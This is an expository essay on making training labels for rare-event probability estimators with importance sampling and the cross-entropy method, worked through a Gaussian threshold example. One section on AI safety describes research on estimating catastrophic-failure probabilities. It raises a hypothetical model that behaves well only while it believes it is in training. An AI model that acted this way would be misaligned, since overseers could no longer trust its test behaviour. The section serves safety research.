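# Training rare-event probability estimators on labels made by importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting

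## Why rare-event estimators lack training labels

A rare event is an outcome that a random system produces very seldom, such as a moderate storm growing into an intense hurricane or a stray neutron spoiling a physics experiment. Engineers and scientists usually want the probability of such an event, but most systems have no formula for it, so they rely on a simulator. Rare-event simulation is the branch of statistics that tries to estimate small probabilities from simulations with a manageable amount of computation.

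Each such calculation covers one case, so a different storm or detector design requires a new calculation. One way to avoid this repetition is to do the calculation for many cases and then fit a model that predicts the probability for cases nobody has simulated. The fitting is ordinary supervised learning, except that correct labels are very hard to get, because plain simulation almost always gives an estimate of zero if the event is rare enough.

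### A label maker and a learner

The method has two stages. First, a label maker runs simulations of an instance, meaning one case whose rare-event probability someone wants, to estimate that probability, p. This estimate is the label. A learner then fits a function to many pairs of instance and label. The fitted function is the learned estimator, and it can predict the probability for a new instance without further simulation.

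For example, Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, study the probability that a quantity with uncertain inputs exceeds a threshold. Calculating this probability requires assuming a mean and variance for each input, so they examine how much the probability changes when those assumptions change. They estimate the probability at many settings of the means and variances using subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, and then fit a polynomial to these noisy estimates by penalised least squares. In their test problem, the probability is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at the nominal settings, and each mean and variance can vary by ten percent.

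Merritt and colleagues decided against training a copy of the simulator that could be sampled many times with little compute. Each setting would need a new copy, and, more importantly, such copies typically fit the bulk of a distribution but miss its tail, where the event lies.

### Systems and starting states

Researchers learn two different functions this way. Merritt and colleagues learn a map from systems to probabilities, because each setting of the means and variances defines a separate random system. Schuetz, Poon and Li (2024) do the same in *RESuM*, where each system is a design for a neutron shield around a particle detector. Five numbers describe a design, and the event is a simulated neutron getting through the shield and creating a troublesome nucleus.

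The other function, called the committor, maps starting states to probabilities for a single random process with fixed rules. Strahan, Finkel and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data*, illustrate it with the probability that a storm, given its present state, will become an intense hurricane before it dissipates. Chemists use it for the probability that a molecular configuration will reach the product of a reaction before it returns to the reactants. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, describe the direct method, which is to estimate the probability at many configurations and fit a neural network to the results.

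A path from one starting state of a process passes through other states, so the rare event's probability from a given state equals its average probability over the states the process reaches a moment later. Strahan and colleagues use this relation to train a network from short simulations without labelling each state separately. Unrelated systems have no such relation, so the learner has only their descriptions to learn from.

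A running example can illustrate both. Let Z be a standard normal variable and let the event be Z > a. Its probability p is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ for a = 4 and 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a = 6. If each threshold a counts as a system, the learner's task is to recover p as a function of a. For the version with starting states, imagine a process that starts at x, takes one standard normal step and must end above 6. Its probability of doing so is that of Z > 6 − x, so a start at x = 2 gives the same 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The example is useful because these probabilities can be computed without simulation, so anyone can compare a label with the true value.

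### What naive sampling gives

Naive sampling draws n times from the original distribution, counts the hits (the draws on which the event occurs) and divides by n. The resulting label is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions equals the true probability p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which is small when p is small, so the useful measure is the relative variance, the variance divided by p². This equals (1 − p)/(np), or about 1/(np) for small p. Its square root, about 1/√(np), is the relative error.

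The product np is the expected number of hits, so the accuracy of a naive label depends on hits and hardly at all on the number of draws as such. With 65,536 draws per label, the running example gives:

| Threshold a | True probability p | Expected hits | Chance that the label is zero | Relative error | Draws needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 88 | practically none | 11% | 7.4 × 10⁴ |
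| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 | 12.5% | 69% | 3.2 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.019 | 98.1% | 730% | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000065 | 99.994% | 12,400% | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |

These numbers of draws are for one label. A training set of 10,000 labels near a = 6, each accurate to ten percent, would take about 10¹⁵ draws. Pigeon and colleagues derive the same relative error, 1/√(np), for the committor and conclude that the naive approach "does not work as such". This approach can become impractical well before probabilities reach one in a billion. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) concerns the chance that a language model reproduces a given passage almost word for word. Detecting the event at all takes about 1/p samples, and estimating its probability with relative error η takes roughly 1/(η²p), which is prohibitive at scale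 even for p around 0.01.

If p = 10⁻⁹ and each label is the fraction of hits in 65,536 draws, the label is zero about 99.993% of the time. Nearly all the other labels come from a single hit and equal 1/65,536, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 15,000 times too large. The labels are unbiased because their expected value is exactly p, but no individual label is close to p.

Labels of zero carry very little information. If 65,536 draws produce no hits, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Instances with p = 10⁻¹⁰ and p = 10⁻²⁰ will both get the label zero almost every time, and no learner can recover a difference of ten orders of magnitude from identical labels.

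A constant guess of zero has a lower squared error than naive sampling once p falls below about 1/n, because the guess's squared error is p² and sampling's is roughly p/n. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note this crossover in their tests on small neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an informal introduction to the research programme behind that paper, gives the related example of a lock that one combination in ten thousand opens. Someone who declares without looking that the lock never opens will have a very small squared error, so errors in this field mean little until they are compared with p.

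With real simulators, each draw can also take a long time to compute. For the neutron shield, Schuetz and colleagues need on the order of 10⁴ simulated events before they can expect any hits, and one run of their detailed simulation takes about 170 hours of processor time. The number of hits is zero or a small whole number, so the label from n simulated events can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. They report that these discrete labels make the usual smooth surrogate models "extremely difficult" to train.

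### Training on the raw outcomes

A naive label is an average of zeros and ones, so in principle a model can be trained on the individual outcomes instead. If the model predicts a probability for each outcome and is trained with squared or logarithmic loss, its expected loss is lowest when it predicts the true p. The model can also learn from hits across similar instances, so no single instance needs many hits.

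But pooling instances does not increase the total number of hits. With 65,536 draws for each of 10,000 instances near a = 6, the 655 million outcomes would contain 0.65 hits on average. Slightly more than half of such training sets would contain no hits.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes the problem worse. It adjusts the model a little after each small batch of examples. Under the logarithmic penalty, an outcome y (0 or 1) moves the log-odds of a prediction f in proportion to y − f. A zero therefore lowers the prediction very slightly, and a hit raises it by a step about 1/f times as large. On average the steps cancel when f equals the true probability p. But with p = 10⁻⁹ and batches of 1,000 outcomes, only about one batch in a million contains a hit. All the others lower the prediction, as they would if p were 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. In *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization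 with Histories for Rare Event Dynamics*, Banushkina and Krivov (2025) describe the same problem in protein folding, where most batches contain few or no rare events and the gradient is uninformative. Their method avoids the small-batch problem by using the entire trajectory at every step, but it still needs transitions in the data.

Raw outcomes can be enough to train on when the event is only moderately rare. Schuetz and colleagues train a network on single neutrons, giving it each neutron's position, momentum and energy, and the shield design. The network replaces the 0 or 1 outcome with a score between 0 and 1, and the average score over many neutrons is much smoother than the count of hits. They used the network to find a design that cut the neutron background by about two thirds, with 3.3% of the computation of a conventional search. This seems a good solution at hit rates around one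 in ten thousand, but at one in a billion the network would have had practically no hits to train on.

### Label error and the learner's error

Label error is easily confused with the learner's error. Label error is the difference between a training instance's label and its true probability. The learner's error is the difference between the learned estimator's prediction for a new instance and that instance's true probability.

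A learner's error can be much smaller or much larger than the error in its labels. At a = 4, naive labels from 65,536 draws have a relative error of 69%, but the average of a hundred independent labels has an error of about 7%, so a learner that smooths over neighbouring thresholds can be far more accurate than the labels it trained on. If the labels are perfect but only cover thresholds from 3 to 4, more simulation per label won't improve predictions outside that range. A learner that draws a straight line through the logarithms of p at 3 and 4 will predict 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ at a = 6, about 18 times the true value.

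Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, divide up the error of networks trained on simulated examples to estimate a statistical model's parameters from data. Part of the error is unavoidable, because finite data do not determine the parameters exactly. Another part arises because the network cannot represent the best possible function exactly, and a further part, the generalization error, arises because it trained on a finite number of examples. The optimiser and any safeguards against overfitting also contribute. In their problem the inputs are noisy and the targets are exact, since the simulator's user chose the parameters. Rare-event labels reverse this, because the instance is exact and the target is noisy. If the description of an instance fixes p and the labels are unbiased, then under squared error the best possible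 function is p itself and the unavoidable part vanishes. Label noise increases the generalization error, which more training examples can in principle reduce.

The shortage of correct probabilities also makes it hard to measure the learner's error, because a test set needs them too. Banushkina and Krivov point out that for realistic molecular systems, brute force can supply them for only a limited number of configurations. An overall score can also hide failure in the region that matters. In their example, the folded state is a thousand times as populous as the transition state, and only 1% of configurations are misclassified, yet ten out of eleven configurations classified as transition states are really folded.

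### The demand from AI safety

Much of the recent interest in very small probabilities comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation to which Wu and colleagues belong. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that outputs 1 when the model's answer would be catastrophic. ARC wants to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D. The usual safeguard is to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them, but if the behaviour is rare enough, even billions of samples may not include an input that causes it. ARC says it does not yet know how to build a detector with the required properties.

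*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives several reasons to care about a failure that does not appear in billions of tests. A deployed model may handle many more inputs than it did in training, and events that were very rare in training may become common afterwards. ARC worries most about a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, giving it a small chance of misbehaving on test inputs. ARC argues that this chance would be much higher than for a harmless model. If so, even a rough estimate could be enough to tell the two apart, and errors larger than the ten percent in the table above would be acceptable.

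The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hopes to train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. Wu and colleagues observe that ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event, in which case the finished model does not account for it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's account of the programme, describes the intended remedy, which is to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's internal workings and then adjust the network until the estimate is acceptably small.

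So far the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has designed its estimators by hand, deriving rules that turn a network's weights into an estimate. The problem doesn't require this, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that allows any method for the related task of estimating a network's average output. One could try to learn an estimator from examples, each consisting of a network, an input distribution and an event, labeled with the event's probability. In ARC's language-model experiments, the target probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method had a budget of about 65,536 model runs (the budget in the table). With that budget, a label from naive sampling would almost always be zero over most of that range.

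## Labels from importance sampling

Under naive sampling, the event happens in almost none of the draws. Importance sampling draws instead from a proposal, an altered distribution under which the event happens often, and gives each hit a weight that corrects for the alteration. Physicists were using the method by about 1950 to calculate how much radiation gets through a nuclear shield. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. Either can happen in the running example, depending on the proposal.

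### The identity and its support condition

Let f be the original density of a draw and q the density of the proposal. Let A be the event, and let 1_A(x) equal 1 if the draw x is in A and 0 otherwise. The true probability p is the integral of f over A. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral changes nothing, so

p = ∫ 1_A(x) f(x) dx = ∫ 1_A(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the average of 1_A(x)w(x) over draws from q, where w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. A label is the sum of the weights of the hits (draws that land in A) among n draws from q, divided by n. If the proposal q makes an outcome in A a thousand times as likely as f does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a hit. Naive sampling is the special case q = f, where every weight is 1.

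Dividing by q is valid only if q is positive wherever the event can happen, meaning at every x in A with f(x) > 0. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) states this support condition, under which q can be zero outside A. Any proposal that meets it gives an unbiased label. If a proposal fails it, the label converges to the probability of the part of the event that the proposal can sample. For example, if the event is Z > 4 and the proposal is uniform between 4 and 5, the labels converge to 3.14 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.9% too low. The error is small only because little of the event's probability lies above 5.

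Computing the weights requires both densities, so whoever makes the labels must control the random numbers that drive the simulator. For a random process, one draw is a whole path, and its weight is the product of the density ratios of its steps. For example, *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) treats a process with two noise sources and 2,000 time steps as a single draw of 4,000 Gaussian numbers.

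### The zero-variance proposal

Each draw contributes 1_A(x)w(x) to the label. This has mean p, and its second moment S is the average of 1_A(x)w(x)² over draws from q. The label's relative variance is therefore (S/p² − 1)/n. The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so S is at least p², and it equals p² only if every draw contributes the same amount. That amount has to be p. The proposal must then be zero outside A and equal to f(x)/p inside it:

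q*(x) = 1_A(x) f(x)/p.

The ideal proposal distribution is the original distribution restricted to the event and rescaled to integrate to one. For Z > 4, it is the rescaled normal tail above 4. Every draw from it lands in the event and has weight p, the event's probability, so a single draw gives an exact label.

However, the weight f(x)/q*(x) equals p, the probability that the label is meant to estimate. One can sometimes draw from q* without knowing p, for instance by running a Markov chain (a random walk through possible outcomes) that never leaves the event. Such draws show what the event looks like when it happens, but they all have the same unknown weight. In practice, one therefore tries to approximate q* with a distribution whose density can be computed.

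### Exponential tilting

The standard way to construct the sampling density is exponential tilting, which multiplies the original density by e^(θx) and rescales it to integrate to one. A positive θ makes large values more likely. Tilting a standard normal density by θ shifts its mean to θ without changing its shape, giving N(θ, 1). The importance weight is then e^(θ²/2 − θx).

For the event Z > a, the natural choice is θ = a, which centres the proposal on the threshold and makes about half the draws hits. Weights fall as x rises, so a hit's weight is at most the weight at the threshold, which is e^(−a²/2). This choice of θ makes that limit as small as possible. At a = 4 the limit is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10.6 times p, so a single draw can add at most about 1% of p to a label averaged over a thousand draws.

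The second moment has a simple form. It is the integral of w(x)f(x) above a, which equals e^(a²/2) times the integral of e^(−ax)f(x). Completing the square turns e^(−ax)f(x) into e^(a²/2)f(x + a), and the integral of f(x + a) above a is P(Z > 2a). Dividing by p² gives

S/p² = e^(a²) · P(Z > 2a) / P(Z > a)².

At a = 4 this is about 5.5, so the relative variance per draw is about 4.5, against about 31,600 for naive sampling. A label made from 1,000 draws has a relative error of about 7%. The same calculation at other thresholds gives:

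| Threshold a | Relative variance per draw, naive | Relative variance per draw, N(a, 1) | Relative error with 1,000 draws from N(a, 1) | Draws from N(a, 1) for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | 3.4 | 5.8% | 340 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 4.5 | 6.7% | 450 |
| 5 | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 5.7 | 7.5% | 570 |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 6.9 | 8.3% | 690 |

Between a = 4 and a = 6, the event becomes about 32,000 times rarer, but the number of draws needed per label rises by only about half. A training set of 10,000 labels near a = 6, each accurate to ten percent, would take about 7 million draws, compared with 10¹⁵ for naive sampling.

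The number of draws needed still grows with a, because for large a the ratio S/p² is close to 1.25a. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a broad class of events driven by Gaussian noise. They hold the threshold fixed and show that the number of draws needed grows as 1/√ε as the noise variance ε shrinks. For one normal variable, shrinking ε amounts to raising a in proportion to 1/√ε. The number grows because the proposal spreads its draws over a width of about 1 whatever the threshold, while Z, when it exceeds a, typically does so by only about 1/a. As a rises, a growing share of the hits land so far above the threshold that their weights are negligible.

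With many random inputs, the usual approach is to move the mean of the proposal to the most likely point of the event. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) do this in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* for the event that a neural network's output exceeds a threshold when its input is Gaussian. They find the point by mixed integer programming, a form of exact optimisation. One shift is enough if the whole event lies on the far side of the flat surface that touches it at that point. Otherwise the proposal must mix several shifts, because a draw that lands in a neglected part of the event can have an enormous weight. Text from a language model has no mean to move, so it needs other proposals, which are discussed later.

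Bai and colleagues call a method asymptotically optimal if S/p² grows at most polynomially with the threshold. A stricter standard, bounded relative error, requires S/p² to stay below some fixed limit. The proposal N(a, 1) is asymptotically optimal but does not have bounded relative error.

A proposal that approximates q* more closely meets both requirements. Just above a high threshold a, the normal density falls off almost exponentially, so one can sample from a shifted exponential distribution that starts at a and has mean excess 1/a. The relative variance per draw is then about 0.010 at a = 4 and 0.003 at a = 6. A single draw therefore gives a label with about 10% error at a = 4, and the same accuracy takes fewer draws as the event gets rarer. Li and colleagues build a similar proposal for events with curved boundaries. They know the boundary only approximately, so they also place a small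 fraction of the draws on the near side of their approximation. Without those draws, the proposal could miss part of the event, and the label would be biased.

They tested it on a wave equation with 2,000 random inputs, using 10,000 draws per estimate. When the probability was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, the relative error was 14% with the shifted Gaussian and 0.8% with the new proposal. Near 10⁻⁷, the errors were 6.6% and 3.8%. At the largest noise level, where the probability was about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, the shifted Gaussian did better. The method also needs derivatives of the simulator and a fairly smooth event boundary.

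### Two measures of proposal quality

Nobody can calculate S exactly outside textbook examples, but two measures are commonly used to judge how good a proposal q is and how many draws it needs. Both compare q with the zero-variance proposal q*. Let r(x) = q*(x)/q(x), which for a hit is the importance weight divided by p. The χ² divergence is the average of r(x) over draws from q*, minus 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is the average of log r(x) over the same draws. Both are zero when q = q*.

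The χ² divergence equals S/p² − 1, so the label's relative variance is exactly χ²/n, and reaching a relative error of η requires χ²/η² draws. The third column of the table above lists the χ² divergence of N(a, 1).

The number of draws needed before a label is likely to be close to p depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that about e^D draws are both necessary and sufficient. If n = e^(D+t), the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term that is small when log r(x) rarely exceeds D by more than t/2. If n = e^(D−t), the label very probably falls far below p, provided that log r(x) stays near D. How precise the e^D estimate is depends on how much log r(x) varies.

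For naive sampling, r(x) is 1/p on every hit, so e^D is also 1/p, the average number of draws needed to produce one hit. For the proposal N(a, 1), e^D is about 4.3 at a = 4 and 6.0 at a = 6. Labels start to be the right size at about this many draws, but precise labels take more, and χ² gives the rate at which the error shrinks from there. D measures the proposal's divergence from q*, not from the original distribution f. The divergence from f would suggest about 3,000 draws at a = 4 and 66 million at a = 6, mostly to cover regions irrelevant to the event.

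*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) reaches the e^D sample size by a different route and also describes how estimates behave with fewer draws. Beh and colleagues find the exact condition for the ratio of label to true probability to converge to 1 along a sequence of problems, such as ever rarer events. The condition is that r(x)/n converges to 0 in probability when x is drawn from q*. The number of draws n must therefore greatly exceed the values that r(x) usually takes, but not those it almost never takes.

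### Why the two measures can disagree

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so e^D is at most 1 + χ². Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses this inequality to compare the two sample sizes. They are close when the samples come from N(a, 1): at a = 4, e^D is 4.3 and 1 + χ² is 5.5. Li and colleagues show that for a flat boundary the ratio of e^D to 1 + χ² tends to 2/e (about 0.74) as the event gets rarer.

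But the gap has no upper limit. A region where r(x) is huge can dominate the average of r(x) even if draws from q* almost never land there, yet it has little effect on D, which averages the logarithm of r(x). An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows how the gap can grow with the number of random inputs. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times and weights the results to represent a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The target here is a whole distribution instead of a rare event, but the same rules apply. The variance rule gives about 3 × 10²¹ repetitions of the 100 flips, while the e^D rule gives about 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of several hundred.

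The variance can also be infinite when D is small, if the proposal's tails are too thin. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for the χ² divergence between two Gaussians. In one dimension, the divergence is infinite unless the proposal's variance is more than half the target's. Nearly the same threshold applies to the event Z > a, since cutting off everything below a leaves the upper tail unchanged. Li and colleagues give the simplest case, the proposal N(0, 1/2). Here f(x)²/q(x) is constant, so all intervals of equal length above a add the same amount to S, which is therefore infinite. D is finite, though when a = 4, e^D is about 170 million, far worse than for naive sampling.

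That proposal is bad by either measure. The two measures give different results for the Gaussian with the smallest D, which has the same mean and variance as q*. (The cross-entropy method, described in the next section, searches for this Gaussian.) At a = 4 its mean is 4.23 and its standard deviation is 0.22. Beh and colleagues prove that e^D for this proposal approaches 1.52 as the threshold rises, so by the e^D rule the required number of samples stops growing. But the proposal's variance is far below one half, so the variance of the label is infinite.

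Most labels from this proposal would be very good. Of 1,000 draws at a = 4, about one lands above 4.9, and only 1.5% of the event's probability lies beyond that point. A typical label is off by about 3%, which is better than the 7% from N(4, 1). Large errors come from extremely rare draws. A draw at 5.3, five standard deviations above the proposal's mean, has a weight of about 1,400p, so it alone would more than double a label made from 1,000 draws. About one draw in 3.5 million lands at least that far out. A training set of 10,000 such labels uses 10 million draws, so it would contain about three labels that are more than twice the true probability, and possibly much higher.

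Li and colleagues saw this pattern in their tests, where a cross-entropy proposal had small measured errors in most runs and large outliers in a few. They attribute it to the mismatch between the thin Gaussian tail and the nearly exponential tail of q*. Beh and colleagues conjecture that naive sampling may converge faster than importance sampling from the Gaussian with the smallest D when there are enough draws for both to work. This is a warning about that Gaussian's tails, but it hardly helps someone making labels for events too rare for naive sampling.

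Chatterjee and Diaconis think that variance is a poor guide when weights have long tails, and Sanz-Alonso points out that an estimate can have infinite mean squared error and still be accurate with overwhelming probability. This seems right for someone who needs one probability. But a training set contains thousands of labels, so it will probably include a one-in-several-thousand outlier, which will affect a learner trained with squared error. Where the exponential proposal described above is available, its D and χ² are both small, so a label maker doesn't have to choose between the two measures.

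### Self-normalised weights

So far the label maker has been able to compute f(x) exactly, but often it can only compute f(x) times an unknown constant. In physics, for instance, the probability of a molecular configuration is proportional to a known function of its energy, but the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is usually too hard to compute. The weights and any labels made from them are then also off by an unknown constant factor.

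The usual remedy is to divide by the total weight of all the draws, hits and misses alike:

self-normalised label = (sum of the weights of the hits) / (sum of all the weights).

The unknown constant appears in both sums and cancels. Self-normalisation needs a stronger support condition: the proposal must be positive wherever f is positive, inside or outside the event, because the denominator estimates the total probability. The zero-variance proposal violates this condition. All its draws are hits, so the self-normalised label is always 1.

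The ratio is also biased, even though its numerator and denominator are both unbiased up to the constant. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, prove that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and give its exact size for large n. For a rare-event label, the bias divided by p is approximately

(1/n) × (average of w(x)² − average of 1_A(x)w(x)²/p),

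where both averages are over draws from q.

This makes a good proposal for ordinary importance sampling a very poor one for the self-normalised kind. With N(4, 1), the average of w(x)² is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million. Almost all of it comes from draws around −4, eight standard deviations below the proposal's mean, which the proposal almost never produces. The relative bias is therefore about 8.9 million divided by n, once n is large enough for the formula to hold. The relative variance per draw is also about 8.9 million, about 280 times that of naive sampling. With only 1,000 draws, the sample usually misses most of the bulk of the original distribution, so the denominator is too small and the label tends to be several times too large.

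A proposal that covers both the bulk and the event works much better. If half the draws come from N(0, 1) and half from N(4, 1), no weight can exceed 2. The relative variance per draw is then about 13 and the relative bias about 1.9/n, so a label from 1,000 draws has a random error of about 11% and a bias of 0.2%. Such mixtures are called defensive proposals: a fixed share of the draws comes from a second distribution as a safeguard. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) studies self-normalised estimates that use them.

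Averaging over many labels reduces their random errors but not a bias they share, so a bias of 0.2% can matter to a learner even though it is negligible beside the 11% random error of a single label. In this example the two would be equal after averaging about 3,500 labels. Deligiannidis and colleagues show that when each estimate has a bias of order 1/n, the mean squared error of the average falls only as C^(−2/3), where C is the total computation, even if one divides the computation optimally between the number of estimates and the draws in each. With unbiased estimates, it falls as 1/C. They also describe a way to remove the bias by running pairs of Markov chains until they meet, which adds little computation when the weights are not too heavy-tailed.

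## Choosing the proposal with the cross-entropy method

In the running example, the proposal obviously belongs near the threshold. The right proposal is harder to see for a simulator with dozens of random inputs, and a training set of 10,000 instances may need 10,000 different proposals, so the label maker has to choose them automatically. A common choice is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1999. He developed it from his 1997 method, which searched for the proposal that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

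### The algorithm

The label maker first chooses a family of distributions, such as all normal distributions, and a score that measures how close a draw comes to the event. In the running example, the score is Z. The steps below follow *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005).

1. Draw N samples from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution, and compute their scores.
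2. Set a provisional threshold that a fraction ρ of the draws reach, usually between 1% and 10%. If it lies beyond the event's own threshold, use the event's threshold instead.
3. Fit a new proposal to the draws that reached the provisional threshold, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Return to step 1 unless the provisional threshold has reached the event's.
5. Draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and compute the label by importance sampling.

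The fit in step 3 is weighted maximum likelihood. It maximises the sum of w(x) log q_v(x) over the kept draws with respect to v, where q_v is the member of the family with parameters v. For normal distributions, this makes the new mean the weighted average of the kept draws and the new variance their weighted variance.

This fit minimises an estimate of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the zero-variance proposal q*. (Cross-entropy is another name for this divergence in Rubinstein's work.) D is the average of log q*(x) − log q_v(x) over draws from q*. The first term doesn't depend on v, so minimising D means maximising the average of log q_v(x) over q*. Because q*(x) = 1_A(x)f(x)/p, that average equals

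(1/p) ∫ 1_A(x) f(x) log q_v(x) dx.

The unknown p only multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which v is best. The integral is an average over the original distribution, so we can estimate it using importance-weighted draws from any earlier proposal. That estimate is the sum in step 3, with the provisional event in place of A until the last round.

The tutorial tests the method on a small network whose five links have random lengths, estimating the probability that the shortest path across the network is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 draws and a final sample of 100,000 gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, with an estimated relative error of 3%. Naive sampling needed 100 million draws for the same accuracy and took about 2,000 times as long.

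For the event Z > 4, with ρ = 10% and enough draws to make sampling noise negligible, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Provisional threshold | Mean of new proposal | Standard deviation of new proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 2.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 3.31 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.89 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.23 | 0.22 |

If the label maker fits only the mean and keeps the variance at 1, three rounds are enough, because wider proposals produce samples further out. The final proposal is N(4.23, 1), whose relative variance per draw is about 4.5, practically the same as for N(4, 1).

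### An optimal fit with infinite variance

The last row of the table is N(4.23, 0.047), the proposal from the previous section whose labels have infinite variance because the proposal's variance is below one half. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. For a normal proposal with variance σ², the exponent of f(x)²/q(x) contains the term (1/(2σ²) − 1)x². Here that coefficient is about 9.7, so f(x)²/q(x) grows without bound and its integral above 4, the second moment, is infinite.

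More simulation in the fitting rounds would not help, since even the optimal fit matches the spread of q*, which narrows as the event gets rarer. The typical label is still close to p, because only 1.7% of p comes from the region more than three proposal standard deviations above the proposal's mean.

The cross-entropy method can also produce much worse labels than naive sampling. Lorek and colleagues tested an event with 100 independent standard normal inputs, which occurs when their sum, divided by ten, passes 3.5 in one direction. This is the running example with a = 3.5 and p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, except that the label maker has to find the direction. They used the cross-entropy method to fit a mixture of 16 normal distributions and kept its variances large enough to guarantee labels with finite variance. Twenty labels, each from 100,000 draws, ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁴. On a logarithmic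 scale, the average error was a factor of about 3,700, whereas naive sampling with as many draws would have had a relative error of about 21%.

Infinite variance and a bad typical label are different faults, and a test for one can miss the other. Infinite variance means that some very improbable draws have enormous weights. A typical label is bad when ordinary samples miss the region that contributes most of p, which can happen whether or not the variance is finite.

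### Where the fitting fails

The provisional thresholds are meant to prevent a cold start, in which the first sample contains no hits and there is nothing to fit the proposal to. In another test by Lorek and colleagues, the event is that a pair of random inputs lands in one of two small discs far from the origin, which has a total probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. Of 20 samples of 100,000 naive draws each, 16 contained no hits. Gradual thresholds help only if the score rises as draws get closer to the event. If the score only records whether the event happened, every draw in a sample without hits scores zero and the threshold can't rise. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) notes that the optimisation halts when no simulated path passes the current threshold. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*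 (2022) avoids a cold start by first using optimisation to find where the event is most likely to occur, then centring the initial proposal there.

The fit can also collapse onto one part of the event. Suppose the event is |Z| > 4 and the proposal has drifted to N(4, 1). A draw below −4 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so later fits use only the upper tail, and nearly every label is about half of p. One safeguard is to keep some draws from the original distribution in every round. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) does this to keep exploring regions where its model of the simulator predicts no failures. These draws will eventually find an overlooked region, but not within any ordinary number of draws if the region has a probability of one in a billion.

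Small mismatches between the proposal and the true distribution multiply in high dimension, because an importance weight is a product of factors, one for each independent input. In the example with 100 inputs, only one direction matters. Suppose the fitted variance is 0.6 instead of 1 in each of the other 99. The label's variance is still finite because 0.6 is above one half, but its second moment is about 4 × 10¹² times as large as with the correct variances. The approximate number of draws needed before labels are the right size, e^D, is about 2,200 times as large.

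This kind of fit is easy to get wrong, partly because a covariance matrix for 100 inputs has 5,050 separate entries to estimate. If a few of the kept draws have most of the total weight, the fit effectively uses only those points, which cover too little of the space. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) reports that the estimated covariance can then collapse towards zero, and proposes fitting the variance along a single direction only.

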